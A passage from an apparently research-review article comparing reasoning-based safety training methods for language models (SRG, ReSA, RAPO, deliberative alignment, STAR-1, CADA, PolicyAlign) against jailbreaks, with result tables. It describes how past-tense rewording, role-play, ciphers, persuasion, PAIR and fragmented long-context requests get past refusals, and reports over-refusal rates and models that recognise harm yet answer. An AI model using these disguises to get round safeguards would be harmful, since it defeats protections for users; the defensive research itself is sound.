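$$t \ge \frac{\delta}{\eta(1-\delta)}\,k$$

If δ and η are both 0.5, the model needs two safety sentences for every wrapping element.

The proof assumes that the model judges the whole mixed prompt at the end. If the trace instead restated the request without its disguise and the model judged that restatement, it would refuse at once, however large *k* was, because the bare goal already scores δ. The proof also assumes that every safety sentence correctly identifies the harm. In the chlorine example, R1-ACT failed because its one safety sentence was wrong, and repeating it wouldn't have helped.

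Wei and colleagues also offer evidence from Qwen3-1.7B. On the hardest of three levels of jailbreak, safety sentences made up 24.8% of the trace when the model refused and 6.4% when it complied. On the easiest level, the shares were 55.1% and 27.2%. But it is unclear whether the extra safety reasoning led to the refusals. They counted a sentence as safety reasoning if it contained a string such as "harm", "illegal" or "can't", and a model that has already decided to refuse will write more sentences like these.

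#### Training and results

RAPO first uses supervised fine-tuning to make the model open every trace with a paragraph of safety analysis. The model writes its own training examples, in which the analysis is two or three sentences long for direct requests, four to six for indirect ones and at least eight for complex ones. RAPO then applies reinforcement learning with a two-part reward.

- **The risk-aware reward** is 1 if the safety paragraph is the right length for the prompt's complexity, 0 if it is too short or too long, and −1 if it contains anything other than safety analysis.
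- **The general reward** is 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

A copy of the original model assigns both. Its instructions define prompts of more than four sentences as complex, so the risk-aware reward largely matches the length of the safety paragraph to the length of the prompt.

The next table gives attack success on WildJailbreak, counting harmful text in the trace as well as the answer, and over-refusal on XSTest.

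| Model | Before | STAR-1 | General reward alone, no warm-up | RAPO | Over-refusal, before → RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 21.3% | 38.5% | 7.4% | 0.8 → 9.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% | 21.8% | 31.4% | 15.8% | 2.4 → 8.8% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 68.7% | 49.4% | 42.5% | 5.6% | 4.0 → 6.4% |

These are large gains, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by less than 3 points on each model. Results against PAIR were more mixed. On Qwen3-1.7B, 17% of PAIR attacks succeeded after RAPO training, compared with 14% after a simpler method that trains the model to state the user's intent.

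Two further results suggest that extra length caused only part of the improvement. Attack success on Qwen3-1.7B was 36.1% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with what appears to be the risk-aware reward alone, which rewards the right length, lowered it only to 34.4%. The general reward alone, which rewards the right decision, lowered it to 22.3%, and both together lowered it to 15.8%. Rewarding length therefore did almost nothing by itself, though it seems to help when the model is also rewarded for the right decision.

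In the last round of training, the judge rated 76% of Qwen3-1.7B's safety paragraphs and 54% of Qwen3-8B's as inadequate, which its instructions define as too short for the prompt. Both models had still become far safer without writing as much as the theory requires.

### Drafting the answer before judging it

A longer trace can also let a model check its answer before giving it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, or ReSA (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), trains models to summarise the answer they would give, check that summary against safety rules, and only then respond, a method it calls "Answer-Then-Check". The idea is that even if a jailbreak hides the purpose of a request, it can't easily hide the purpose of the answer.

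Ordinary models won't draft harmful answers, so the team used Dolphin, a model without refusal training, and kept only the answers that Llama-Guard labelled unsafe. Another model condensed each answer to between one and five sentences, and a third wrote the check. The full dataset has about 80,000 examples. More than half are harmless, and many of those imitate the style of a jailbreak.

Cao and colleagues trained two chat models. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT requests rose from 50.1% to 90.5%, averaged over the plain wording and seven kinds of attack. Reinforcement learning on the same format raised it to 99.3%. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 6.4% to 2.8%, and then to 0.8% after reinforcement learning. A random subset of 500 examples worked about as well as the full set.

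Drafting an answer before checking its safety may help a little compared with careful checking alone. The closest comparison is between ReSA, which drafts first, and the ReSA team's own version of deliberative alignment, which reasons about policies without a draft. On one set of 313 PAIR prompts, ReSA gave 281 safe responses and deliberative alignment gave 265, a difference of about two standard errors. On PAP prompts, the counts were 303 and 299, a difference that could easily be chance.

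The drawback is that the model writes harmful text in its drafts by design. On a scale where 1 is harmless, the drafts averaged 0.79 after fine-tuning, and only 0.62 for plain harmful requests. Cao and colleagues suggest hiding the draft from users, but that isn't possible when people run the model themselves.

The other remedy is to reward harmless drafts during reinforcement learning, which raised the average to 0.995. This solves the problem but undermines the original idea, because a harmless draft no longer exposes a hidden purpose and leaves the check almost nothing to catch. Yet this was the safest version of the model, so the method can't need harmful drafts to succeed.

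### Length, content or decisiveness?

Reasoning length explains less of the difference in safety results than the other factors discussed here. No study here varied length while keeping the author, content and rewards the same, so longer reasoning could still have a moderate benefit. That benefit would be most likely for prompts written in a cipher or spread over several steps, where the model has to work out what the user wants before it can judge the request.

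Decisiveness matters more than length, but only when the model considers the request before deciding. In its default traces, DeepSeek-R1 often recognized the harm but then kept weighing the request's innocent framing. SafePath's "I can't answer" opening committed the model to a refusal before it had considered the request.

Safety reasoning seems to need to cover only what the user would actually get and whether that is harmful. The models can often judge this already, so training mostly has to make them do so early and act on the result. A few sentences of reasoning can be enough for most of the prompts in these tests, provided that the training data also includes harmless requests where the reasoning concludes that the model should help.

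## Does training with reasoning protect better against unseen jailbreaks?

Zhang and colleagues wrapped every harmful training request in a jailbreak template, so their models were trained on disguised requests. Developers can't collect every disguise in advance. A harder test is to train models only on plain harmful requests and then try unseen jailbreaks, meaning kinds of disguise that weren't in the safety training. Models trained with reasoning usually do much better on this test than models trained on bare refusals. But reasoning doesn't account for all of the advantage, and the advantage shrinks when an attacker can keep adjusting the prompt.

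### The shortcut hypothesis

Refusal training can fail when a harmful request is simply reworded in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewording and 88% when the attacker had 20 attempts at each request. Future-tense rewordings were less effective, reaching 61% with 20 attempts.

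Training on bare refusals could fix this weakness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data and ordinary conversations the rest, attack success fell from 74% to 0%. The model also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. So a model can learn from bare refusals to resist a disguise that is in its training data, but it remains an open question how it handles disguises that are not.

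The shortcut hypothesis is that bare refusals teach a model to react to surface features. A model that only has to write "I'm sorry" after undisguised harmful requests can do so by recognizing typical phrases and dangerous nouns, without working out who might be harmed. A disguise that changes the wording therefore removes the cue. A reasoning trace has to identify the harm, so writing one should make the model use what it learned about harm from its original training text, which applies however the user words the request. *Safety is Not Only About Refusal* (2025) makes a similar argument for training models to reason before they respond.

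### The same requests with and without reasoning

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on Meta's LLaMA-3.1 base models, which had learned to predict text but not had safety training. They trained one version on 5,000 plain harmful instructions with direct refusals, and another on the same instructions with reasoning followed by a refusal. GPT-4o wrote the responses for both, and both training sets also included 30,000 harmless instructions. The reasoning method is called SRG, after the paper's title.

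The table gives attack success rates. Only the first row resembles the training data.

| Attack | Test prompts | 8B, refusals | 8B, SRG | 70B, refusals | 70B, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 200 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Role-play | 200 | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher | 200 | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 100 | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
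| Persuasion | 50 | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| PAIR | 50 | 96.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% | 58.0% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The two kinds of training look almost equally good on plain requests, so a developer who tested only those would miss nearly all of the differences in the table. SRG also greatly reduced the success of role-play and cipher attacks on three other base models (Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2).

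Training on more refusals didn't reliably improve protection against jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmful instructions in the training set from 800 to 5,000, the refusal-trained 8B model got better at resisting plain harmful requests and requests reworded in the past tense. But role-play attacks succeeded more often (45.5% of the time, up from 31.5%), and so did cipher and persuasion attacks. The shortcut hypothesis predicts this result, though the larger set also had a higher proportion of harmless instructions, which may have made the model more willing to help.

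The two versions may have differed in more than their responses to harmful requests. In the smaller experiment, the 8B model scored 66.9% on grade-school maths after SRG and 8.3% after refusal training. A gap that large suggests SRG's harmless examples contained reasoning too. If so, the SRG model had practised reasoning on both harmful and harmless prompts, and some of its resistance to jailbreaks may come from that extra practice.

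### Could the refusal-trained model have refused?

If bare refusals teach a shortcut, the model might still be able to recognise disguised harm but usually fail to do so. Wang and colleagues tested for this ability with best-of-*N* sampling. They drew *N* random responses to each jailbreak and counted the attack as successful only if Llama-Guard judged all *N* unsafe.

With 64 responses per prompt, the attack success rate against the refusal-trained 8B model fell from 45.5% to 5% for role-play, from 58% to 16.5% for ciphers and from 92% to 32% for persuasion. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough safety knowledge but that refusal training fails to bring it out consistently.

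That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because best-of-*N* is very lenient. Repeated tries help the model here, so one that responds safely only 5% of the time would pass 96% of the time with 64 independent tries. A rambling answer with no useful content would also count as "safe", even though it isn't a refusal. The judge's mistakes add up over repeated tries too. If the judge wrongly passed 3% of harmful answers, independently each time, a model that always complied would pass 86% of the time with 64 tries.

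The refusal-trained model still refuses occasionally in the test, so these attacks make refusal less likely but not impossible. The test provides less evidence about whether those refusals come from understanding the harm.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Wang and colleagues explain the failure with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and face another. In their informal version,

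$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here ε<sub>test</sub> is the error on new data, in this case the success rate of unseen jailbreaks, and ε<sub>train</sub> is the error on familiar data. The term *d* measures how differently the model represents familiar and new prompts, and λ is the error that training on familiar data cannot remove. More training examples can reduce ε<sub>train</sub>, but if the model represents a disguised request very differently from a plain one, *d* stays large and the bound allows many failures.

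The refusal-trained 8B model's test error on the cipher attack was 58%. If we take its 3.5% failure rate on plain requests as the training error, *d* and λ must add up to at least 54.5 percentage points. For SRG, both errors were zero, so the bound doesn't constrain *d*.

To see whether *d* was the problem, Wang and colleagues projected the models' internal states onto a two-dimensional plot. In the refusal-trained model, disguised harmful requests overlapped with harmless ones. In the SRG model, nearly all disguised harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones and closer to undisguised harmful ones.

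The plots fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. The paper never calculates *d*, and a two-dimensional plot can leave out most of what a model represents. The inequality also sets only an upper limit, so a large *d* allows failures but doesn't cause them. Any method that stopped the attacks might produce a similar plot, and two methods without reasoning did.

### Which part of the reasoning helps?

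Besides reasoning, SRG's traces contain GPT-4o's reflections with safety scores and a final check of those scores before the answer. Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using the smaller training set and the 8B model.

| Training target | Plain requests | Role-play | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 7.5% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning only | 2.0% | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| Reasoning and reflection | 1.0% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
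| Reasoning, reflection and final check | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Reasoning alone made no measurable difference against role-play, with results within 3 prompts out of 200 of those for bare refusals. In the paper's printed example, the model wrote that the request was illegal and harmful, then played the role anyway. With reflection added, the model gave its own draft the lowest safety score but still answered. Only the final check, which made the answer depend on the lowest score, led to a refusal. Recognizing the harm and then answering anyway resembles the wavering in DeepSeek-R1's default traces.

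The cipher result looks different, since reasoning alone stopped almost every attack. This attack presents the conversation as being in code and gives the model examples of harmful questions with answers. Starting with a reasoning trace may break the pattern of those examples, but the paper doesn't test this.

The main models were probably also trained with the reflection and the final check, although Wang and colleagues describe them as using only instructions about reasoning patterns. The complete version in the ablation, which includes both, has exactly the same scores as the main 8B model trained on the smaller set.

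#### Who wrote the reasoning

The teacher model and its instructions mattered as much as the presence of reasoning. The "general" instructions in the next table cover how to reason, and the "safety" instructions add ten considerations, such as the user's intent, the law and the model's proper role. All rows are for the 8B model trained on the larger dataset.

| Teacher and instructions | Plain | Role-play | Cipher | Past tense | Persuasion |
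|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, refusals only | 3.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 50.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o, general | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 12.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek 32B, general | 18.0% | 37.0% | 26.5% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek 32B, safety | 2.0% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 34.0% | 42.0% |

With general instructions, a student trained on traces from DeepSeek's 32B reasoning model was less safe on plain and past-tense requests than one trained on GPT-4o's bare refusals. The safety instructions removed most of that weakness. A developer who simply copied a reasoning model's refusals and traces could therefore end up with a less safe model than one trained on bare refusals.

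#### Methods without reasoning

Wang and colleagues also compared SRG with two methods that act directly on a model's internal states. Representation rerouting (RR) trains the model so that harmful content no longer leads to the internal states that produce a harmful answer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the internal states during training and teaches the model to stay safe anyway.

SRG, RR and LAT were all applied to Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model, which already had safety training. Persuasion attacks succeeded 32% of the time before any further training, 26% after SRG, 4% after RR and 2% after LAT. Past-tense attacks succeeded 21%, 6%, 2% and 2% of the time, in the same order. The gap between SRG and the other two is clear for persuasion attacks (13 successes out of 50, against 2 and 1) but could be due to chance for past-tense attacks.

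Good protection against unseen jailbreaks therefore doesn't require reasoning, but the alternatives have problems. LAT answered only 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 92% for SRG. RR was also hard to reproduce. When Wang and colleagues trained it themselves, persuasion attacks succeeded 12% of the time instead of 4%. Applying their RR training on top of SRG lowered that rate to 8%, so developers may be able to use both.

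### Reasoning-to-Defend

In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning traces in which every step ends with a label of safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote traces for 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 52,000 ordinary instructions, and a guard model corrected the labels.

An extra term in the loss teaches the model to choose the right label. If the model gives probability *a* to the correct label and *b* to its opposite, the term is

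$$-\log \sigma(\log a - \log b) = -\log\frac{a}{a+b}$$

where σ is the logistic function. The term is close to zero when the model strongly prefers the correct label and grows as the opposite label becomes more likely.

The test used 100 harmful requests and three kinds of transferred attack, where prompts developed against one model are reused on others. GCG adds a computer-generated string to the request, and the hand-written jailbreaks come from a public collection. The baseline, Safety-tuned Llamas, mixes safety examples into ordinary instruction data without teaching the model to reason. The figures below are averages over six chat models.

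| Attack | No defence | Safety-tuned Llamas | Reasoning-to-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (transferred) | 51.7% | 10.2% | 3.0% |
| GCG (transferred) | 60.7% | 17.8% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 71.0% | 16.8% | 11.7% |

Reasoning-to-Defend was safer on average against all three attacks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the method also adds the labels and the extra loss term. Some of the test requests also come from AdvBench, so the models had probably seen them in plain form during training, though the disguises were new.

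Training on reasoning without labels helped far more here than it did against role-play in the SRG ablation. Across seven models and the three attacks, average attack success was 54% with no defence, 20% after training on the traces without labels, and 7% with the full method. Results varied a lot between models. Against Vicuna, a 7B chat model, hand-written jailbreaks still succeeded 82% of the time when the traces had no labels, compared with 37% when they did.

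Zhu and colleagues trained three reasoning models with the full method, which lowered average attack success from 50% to 7%. When they cut the reasoning short at test time, so that responses averaged only about 30 words, attack success rose only to 11%. Most of the protection therefore didn't depend on writing a long trace in response to the attack. Training on the traces seems to have changed how the models first react to a prompt, which fits with evidence from Ri and colleagues that models have often settled on a decision before they reason.

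This supports one part of the shortcut hypothesis and weakens the other. Training on traces may well teach a model a better way to recognise harm than training on bare refusals does, but the model doesn't always need to reason again to recognise it.

### Encoded and multilingual requests

Encoded requests are the clearest case where reasoning at test time should help, because the model has to decode a message before it can judge it. A model that must refuse or comply in its first few words can't decode the message first. In an example OpenAI published, o1 decoded a message letter by letter in its trace, identified that the user wanted to avoid the police, considered OpenAI's policy and refused.

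OpenAI tested deliberative alignment on encoded and multilingual jailbreaks that were absent from the safety training. Its announcement reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios" but gives no figures for it. The announcement compares o1 with GPT-4o and other companies' models, but the models differ in far more than the training target.

OpenAI's early reasoning models look less robust against the past-tense attack. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 20 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 84% of requests against o1-mini and 78% against o1-preview, as judged by GPT-4. Under a stricter judge, both rates were 50%. In summaries of their reasoning, the models often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, then treated it as a question about history and answered it. Their answers did tend to be less specific than those of ordinary chat models.

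Training a model on only a reasoning model's refusals can make it easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, three open models learned from o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts. Jailbreaks then succeeded more often against all three, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The effect on languages missing from the training data varied by model. Removing the more nuanced refusals from the training data reduced the damage and sometimes reversed it. The experiment didn't include training on reasoning traces, so it can't show whether reasoning would have prevented the problem.

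Nor do traces always win, since experiments with a method called CADA found that direct refusals mostly beat policy-citing traces under attack.

### Requests that the model has to piece together

In the attacks so far, the prompt contains the harmful request, even if it is in code or inside a story. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, instead split each of 100 AdvBench requests into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole goal, and in most tests scattered them through long passages from books. They ended each prompt by asking the model, in neutral terms, to combine the facts. As a control, they put the complete request in the same kind of text.

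Fifteen leading models responded safely to an average of 95% to 100% of the complete requests, depending on the length of the surrounding text. When they had to assemble the request, the average was 55% with no surrounding text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of it.

Losing track of the fragments usually wasn't why the models failed. For example, gpt-oss-20b pieced together harmless goals with the same structure at least 95% of the time. It could evidently combine the fragments, but it often didn't treat the result as it would have treated a direct request.

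Fu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's 7B model after training on STAR-1's full traces or SafePath's eight-token phrase.

| Model | Safe, complete requests | Safe, assembled requests | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With STAR-1 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% |
| With SafePath | 100.0% | 82.3% | 41.2% |

Both versions were completely safe on direct requests but less reliable on requests they had to assemble. SafePath did much better than STAR-1 on the assembled requests, though STAR-1 should have had the advantage if training on longer traces taught a model to look deeper into a request. Both versions also refused more than a third of harmless questions, so part of their safety probably comes from refusing too readily. The scores may also overstate the safety of all three models, because a small model that can't assemble the request counts as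 safe.

More reasoning at test time did help. Averaged over different lengths of text, gpt-oss-120b responded safely to 27.0% of assembled requests at its low reasoning setting, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Fu and colleagues also classified the failures of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It failed to recognise the assembled goal as harmful in 72.7% of all responses at the low setting and 13.0% at the high setting.

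This seems to contradict the finding that Reasoning-to-Defend models stay safe when their reasoning is cut short, but the difference is probably in the prompts. A role-play or persuasive appeal still contains the harmful request, which a well-trained model may recognise immediately. When the request is scattered in fragments, the model has to put them together before it can recognise the request.

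### New attacks and adaptive attacks

An attack can be new to a model because its form was missing from the training data, like the past-tense questions, or because it uses the model's replies to improve the next attempt. Most of the tests above use the first kind. Fu and colleagues, for example, wrote their fragments in advance and tested each model once.

PAIR is the main adaptive attack in these studies, and it is where reasoning helps least. In the SRG experiments, it had up to 60 prompts for each request and still succeeded on 68% of them against the 8B model, compared with 96% after refusal training. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these figures would correspond to about 1.9% and 5.2% per attempt. SRG would then have made each attempt almost three times less likely to work, but a persistent attacker would still usually succeed. (Real attempts aren't independent,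 because PAIR learns from its failures.)

Reasoning-to-Defend shows a similar gap. Transferred PAIR prompts succeeded 3% of the time on average. On HarmBench, a separate test with a different judge, PAIR succeeded 15% of the time, down from 31% without the defence. Two of the six models were no harder to attack than before. Two non-adaptive attacks on the same benchmark succeeded less than 4% of the time.

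Developers can respond to such attacks by adding instructions when the model is in use. Wang and colleagues noticed that most successful PAIR prompts relied on invented roles or scenarios, so they added a line before each query telling the model to consider safety even in virtual situations. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 14% on the 8B SRG model and from 58% to 4% on the 70B one. The same line made no difference to the refusal-trained 8B model, which still failed on 96% of requests. This result suggests that a model trained to reason about safety can use a new warning without being retrained. It doesn't show that SRG can resist an unfamiliar adaptive attack, because Wang and colleagues wrote the line after studying the attacks.

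## Does citing a written policy in the trace improve behaviour?

The one-line warning that protected the SRG models from PAIR was a written rule that the models read just before answering. Some developers instead train models to remember written rules and cite them in their traces. OpenAI trains its o-series models this way, and several open datasets copy the idea. Models usually become safer after this training, but the training data also differs in who writes the traces, how strictly a judge filters them and which requests they cover. The closest comparisons give little evidence that the citations themselves make models safer, and some evidence that they encourage over-refusal.

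### How models learn to cite rules

Earlier training methods also relied on written policies, but only to label the training data. The model saw which answers were good or bad and never read the policy itself. OpenAI argues that this forces the model to work out the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the text directly, using context distillation in steps 2 to 4:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
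2. Have the model respond to safety-related prompts with the relevant rules in view, referring to them in its trace.
3. Have a judge model, which also sees the rules, score the results, and discard the poor ones.
4. Fine-tune the model on the rest, without the rules.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the same judge supplies the reward with the rules in view.

The method in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require anyone to write traces or answers by hand. The full paper also reports ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. In these experiments, fine-tuning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason safely, and reinforcement learning then refined the reasoning.

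That is a good reason to keep both stages, but it doesn't separate the effect of citing rules from the effect of reasoning about harm. The fine-tuning traces do both at once, and the judge uses the rules in both stages. The same problem affects OpenAI's tests on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Isolating the effect of citations would require training a second model through the same stages, with traces that never mention a rule.

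STAR-1 is an open version of the first four steps. Wang and colleagues wrote eight policies, one for each category of harm, drawing on the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and a list of rules with the expected responses. GPT-4o sorted the requests by category to match each one with its policy. A trace got full marks for its use of the rules only if it applied those that fit the request and no others.

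Wang and colleagues credit this policy-grounded reasoning for STAR-1's lead over SafeChain, whose traces don't cite policies. The table gives the average share of safe responses on four tests for two DeepSeek models, with 1,000 training examples in each case.

| Training set | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, random sample | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| STAR-1, medium grades | 76.0% | 83.9% |
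| STAR-1, top grades | 90.3% | 93.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 had a policy in its prompt when it generated both STAR-1 sets, yet choosing the examples with top grades added 12 points. Selection therefore accounts for almost half of STAR-1's 25-point lead over SafeChain. The other 13 points could come from the citations, but SafeChain also had a different teacher and different requests. More than half of SafeChain's requests are harmless, so a random sample of 1,000 contains fewer than 500 harmful ones, while STAR-1 has 1,000.

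### Long rules, short principles and plain refusals

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu et al., 2026) compares two ways of telling a model what is allowed. The first is a long list of rules covering twelve categories of hazard, which the model has to reason through and cite. The second is a few simple principles, such as reflecting well on social norms and the law, together with example cases. The paper likens the rules to statutes and the cases to precedents, which show how a court applied a statute to particular facts.

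#### In the prompt

They first tested each version without any training by putting it in the prompts of two Llama 3 chat models and Deepthought-8B, an open reasoning model. The table gives attack success on StrongREJECT.

| Model | Safety instructions | Plain requests | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.6% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| | Long rules | 2.6% | 78.3% | 62.3% |
| | Principles and cases | 0.3% | 72.2% | 55.6% |
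| Llama 3 70B | None | 1.3% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| | Long rules | 0.6% | 58.5% | 51.1% |
| | Principles and cases | 0.0% | 55.2% | 38.8% |
| Deepthought-8B | None | 6.2% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| | Long rules | 1.6% | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| | Principles and cases | 0.3% | 48.4% | 19.8% |

The long rules made the chat models much easier to jailbreak and the reasoning model harder to jailbreak. But the prompt with principles and cases had a similar effect under PAIR, so the rules are probably not the main cause. Both prompts also include an instruction to reason about safety before answering, which may help a model that has learned to reason but confuse one that hasn't.

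Principles and cases did better than long rules in all nine comparisons, though most of the differences are small. For Llama 3 8B under PAIR, the difference is about 19 requests out of 313, or less than two standard errors. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list draws the model's attention to the hazards on it and away from others. The experiment can't test this, because the prompt with example cases also has shorter rules.

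The long rules also made all three models less helpful on XSTest's harmless questions. Jin and colleagues think the rules make a model fixate on words that sound dangerous, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

#### In the training data

In the second experiment, two of the models were fine-tuned on 500 harmful requests from BeaverTails. The target responses were one fixed refusal, reasoning traces about the rules for the request's category, or reasoning traces based on principles and cases. The test prompts contained no safety instructions.

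| Model | Training target | Plain requests | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.6% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| | Direct refusal | 0.0% | 37.1% | 9.0% |
| | Rule-based traces | 1.8% | 38.0% | 15.0% |
| | Case-based traces | 0.3% | 30.5% | 12.2% |
| Deepthought-8B | None | 6.2% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| | Direct refusal | 0.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| | Rule-based traces | 2.9% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
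| | Case-based traces | 0.3% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Direct refusal was safest in three of the four attack tests. On Deepthought-8B under PAIR, it beat both kinds of trace by more than seven standard errors. Case-based traces did better than direct refusal only on Llama 3 8B under PAIR, by less than two standard errors.

In the paper's summary, Jin and colleagues conclude that safety reasoning in training improves safety while preserving helpfulness, and that cases work better than long rules. They say that direct refusal improves safety too, but not that it mostly beat both kinds of trace. They also leave direct refusal out of the later tables that compare their final method with alternatives. Cases did outperform rules, but the margin varied. Under PAIR, it was 7.5 points on Llama 3 8B and only 1.3 points, or about four requests, on Deepthought-8B.

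They argue against direct refusal because, they report, it made the models refuse harmless requests indiscriminately. This fits the high over-refusal rates in other studies of bare refusals and may explain part of direct refusal's success against attacks. Case-based traces reduced helpfulness much less. The share of XSTest questions that the models answered fell from 88.0% to 85.2% on Llama 3 8B and from 88.8% to 86.6% on Deepthought-8B. Rule-based traces reduced helpfulness more than case-based ones did.

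#### Rewarding any reasoning at all

The final method, case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), replaces fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on 500 harmful requests. The model receives the short principles and example cases during training. It gets a reward of −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing with reasoning. A penalty keeps it close to the original model. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, so citing a rule doesn't increase it.

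| Model | PAIR, case-based fine-tuning | PAIR, CADA | PAP, case-based fine-tuning | PAP, CADA | XSTest questions answered, CADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30.5% | 20.4% | 12.2% | 8.1% | 89.1% |
| Deepthought-8B | 78.6% | 76.2% | 31.1% | 23.0% | 91.2% |

CADA made Llama 3 8B safer than training on direct refusals did, and the model answered slightly more harmless questions than before training. But on Deepthought-8B, PAIR attacks still succeeded about three times out of four after CADA, compared with half the time after training on direct refusals. Jin and colleagues didn't run the same reinforcement learning with the long rules in the prompt, so they can't tell whether CADA needs the cases.

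### Do the rules have to be in the trace?

A model can also read its rules in the prompt, look them up, or follow them without mentioning them. Three studies from 2026 compare some of these options.

In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote five safety rules based on OpenAI's specifications and added general rules about being helpful. They tested the rules in the prompt, then used them for context distillation. The table gives the average share of safe responses on six sets of jailbreaks.

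| Method | DeepSeek 14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Context distillation with the same rules | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| RealSafe-R1 instructions | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| STAR-1 | 56.6% | 62.5% |
| STAR-S | 93.6% | 95.8% |

(For STAR-S on Qwen3-14B, one table in the paper prints an average of 94.2%, but the six scores average 95.8%.)

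Models trained on traces from the RealSafe-R1 instructions were about as safe as those trained with the five rules, but they also refused many harmless requests. Models trained on STAR-1, whose traces do cite policies, were far less safe, though STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, while Wu and colleagues trained on 5,000 requests from WildJailbreak.

STAR-S also trains the model to correct mistakes. Some traces start with flawed reasoning that leads towards a harmful answer, and the model has to recover with the rules in its context. If it still doesn't refuse, it gets a hint that the request is harmful and the reasoning may be wrong. The loss excludes the flawed opening, so the model learns only the recovery. Wu and colleagues then repeat the process, using the improved model to write the traces.

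Even with the same rules, safety also depended on which model wrote the traces. DeepSeek's 14B model responded safely to between 87.4% and 92.9% of jailbreaks when it learned from traces written by other companies' models, compared with 81.1% when it learned from its own traces by plain distillation.

The content of the rules also affects over-refusal. Removing the general rules about helpfulness raised over-refusal from 11.6% to 15.9% on the DeepSeek model and from 14.1% to 18.7% on Qwen3-14B, while safety hardly changed. A policy that lists only prohibitions seems to teach a model to look only for violations.

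#### Following a policy without quoting it

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains chat models to follow a policy without requiring a trace or a citation. It starts with two copies of a model and shows the policy to only one. The copy without the policy writes a response, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the copy with the policy. Training mainly uses the prompts on which the policy changes the model's behaviour most.

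The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with harmful answers averaged over four tests and general ability over three.

| Method | Harmful answers | XSTest questions answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| Fine-tuning on safe example responses | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

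The other two models also gave the fewest harmful answers with PolicyAlign. A written policy can therefore change a model's behaviour without the model learning to recite it. The study has no version in which the model cites the policy, so citations might still improve behaviour further.

#### Looking rules up

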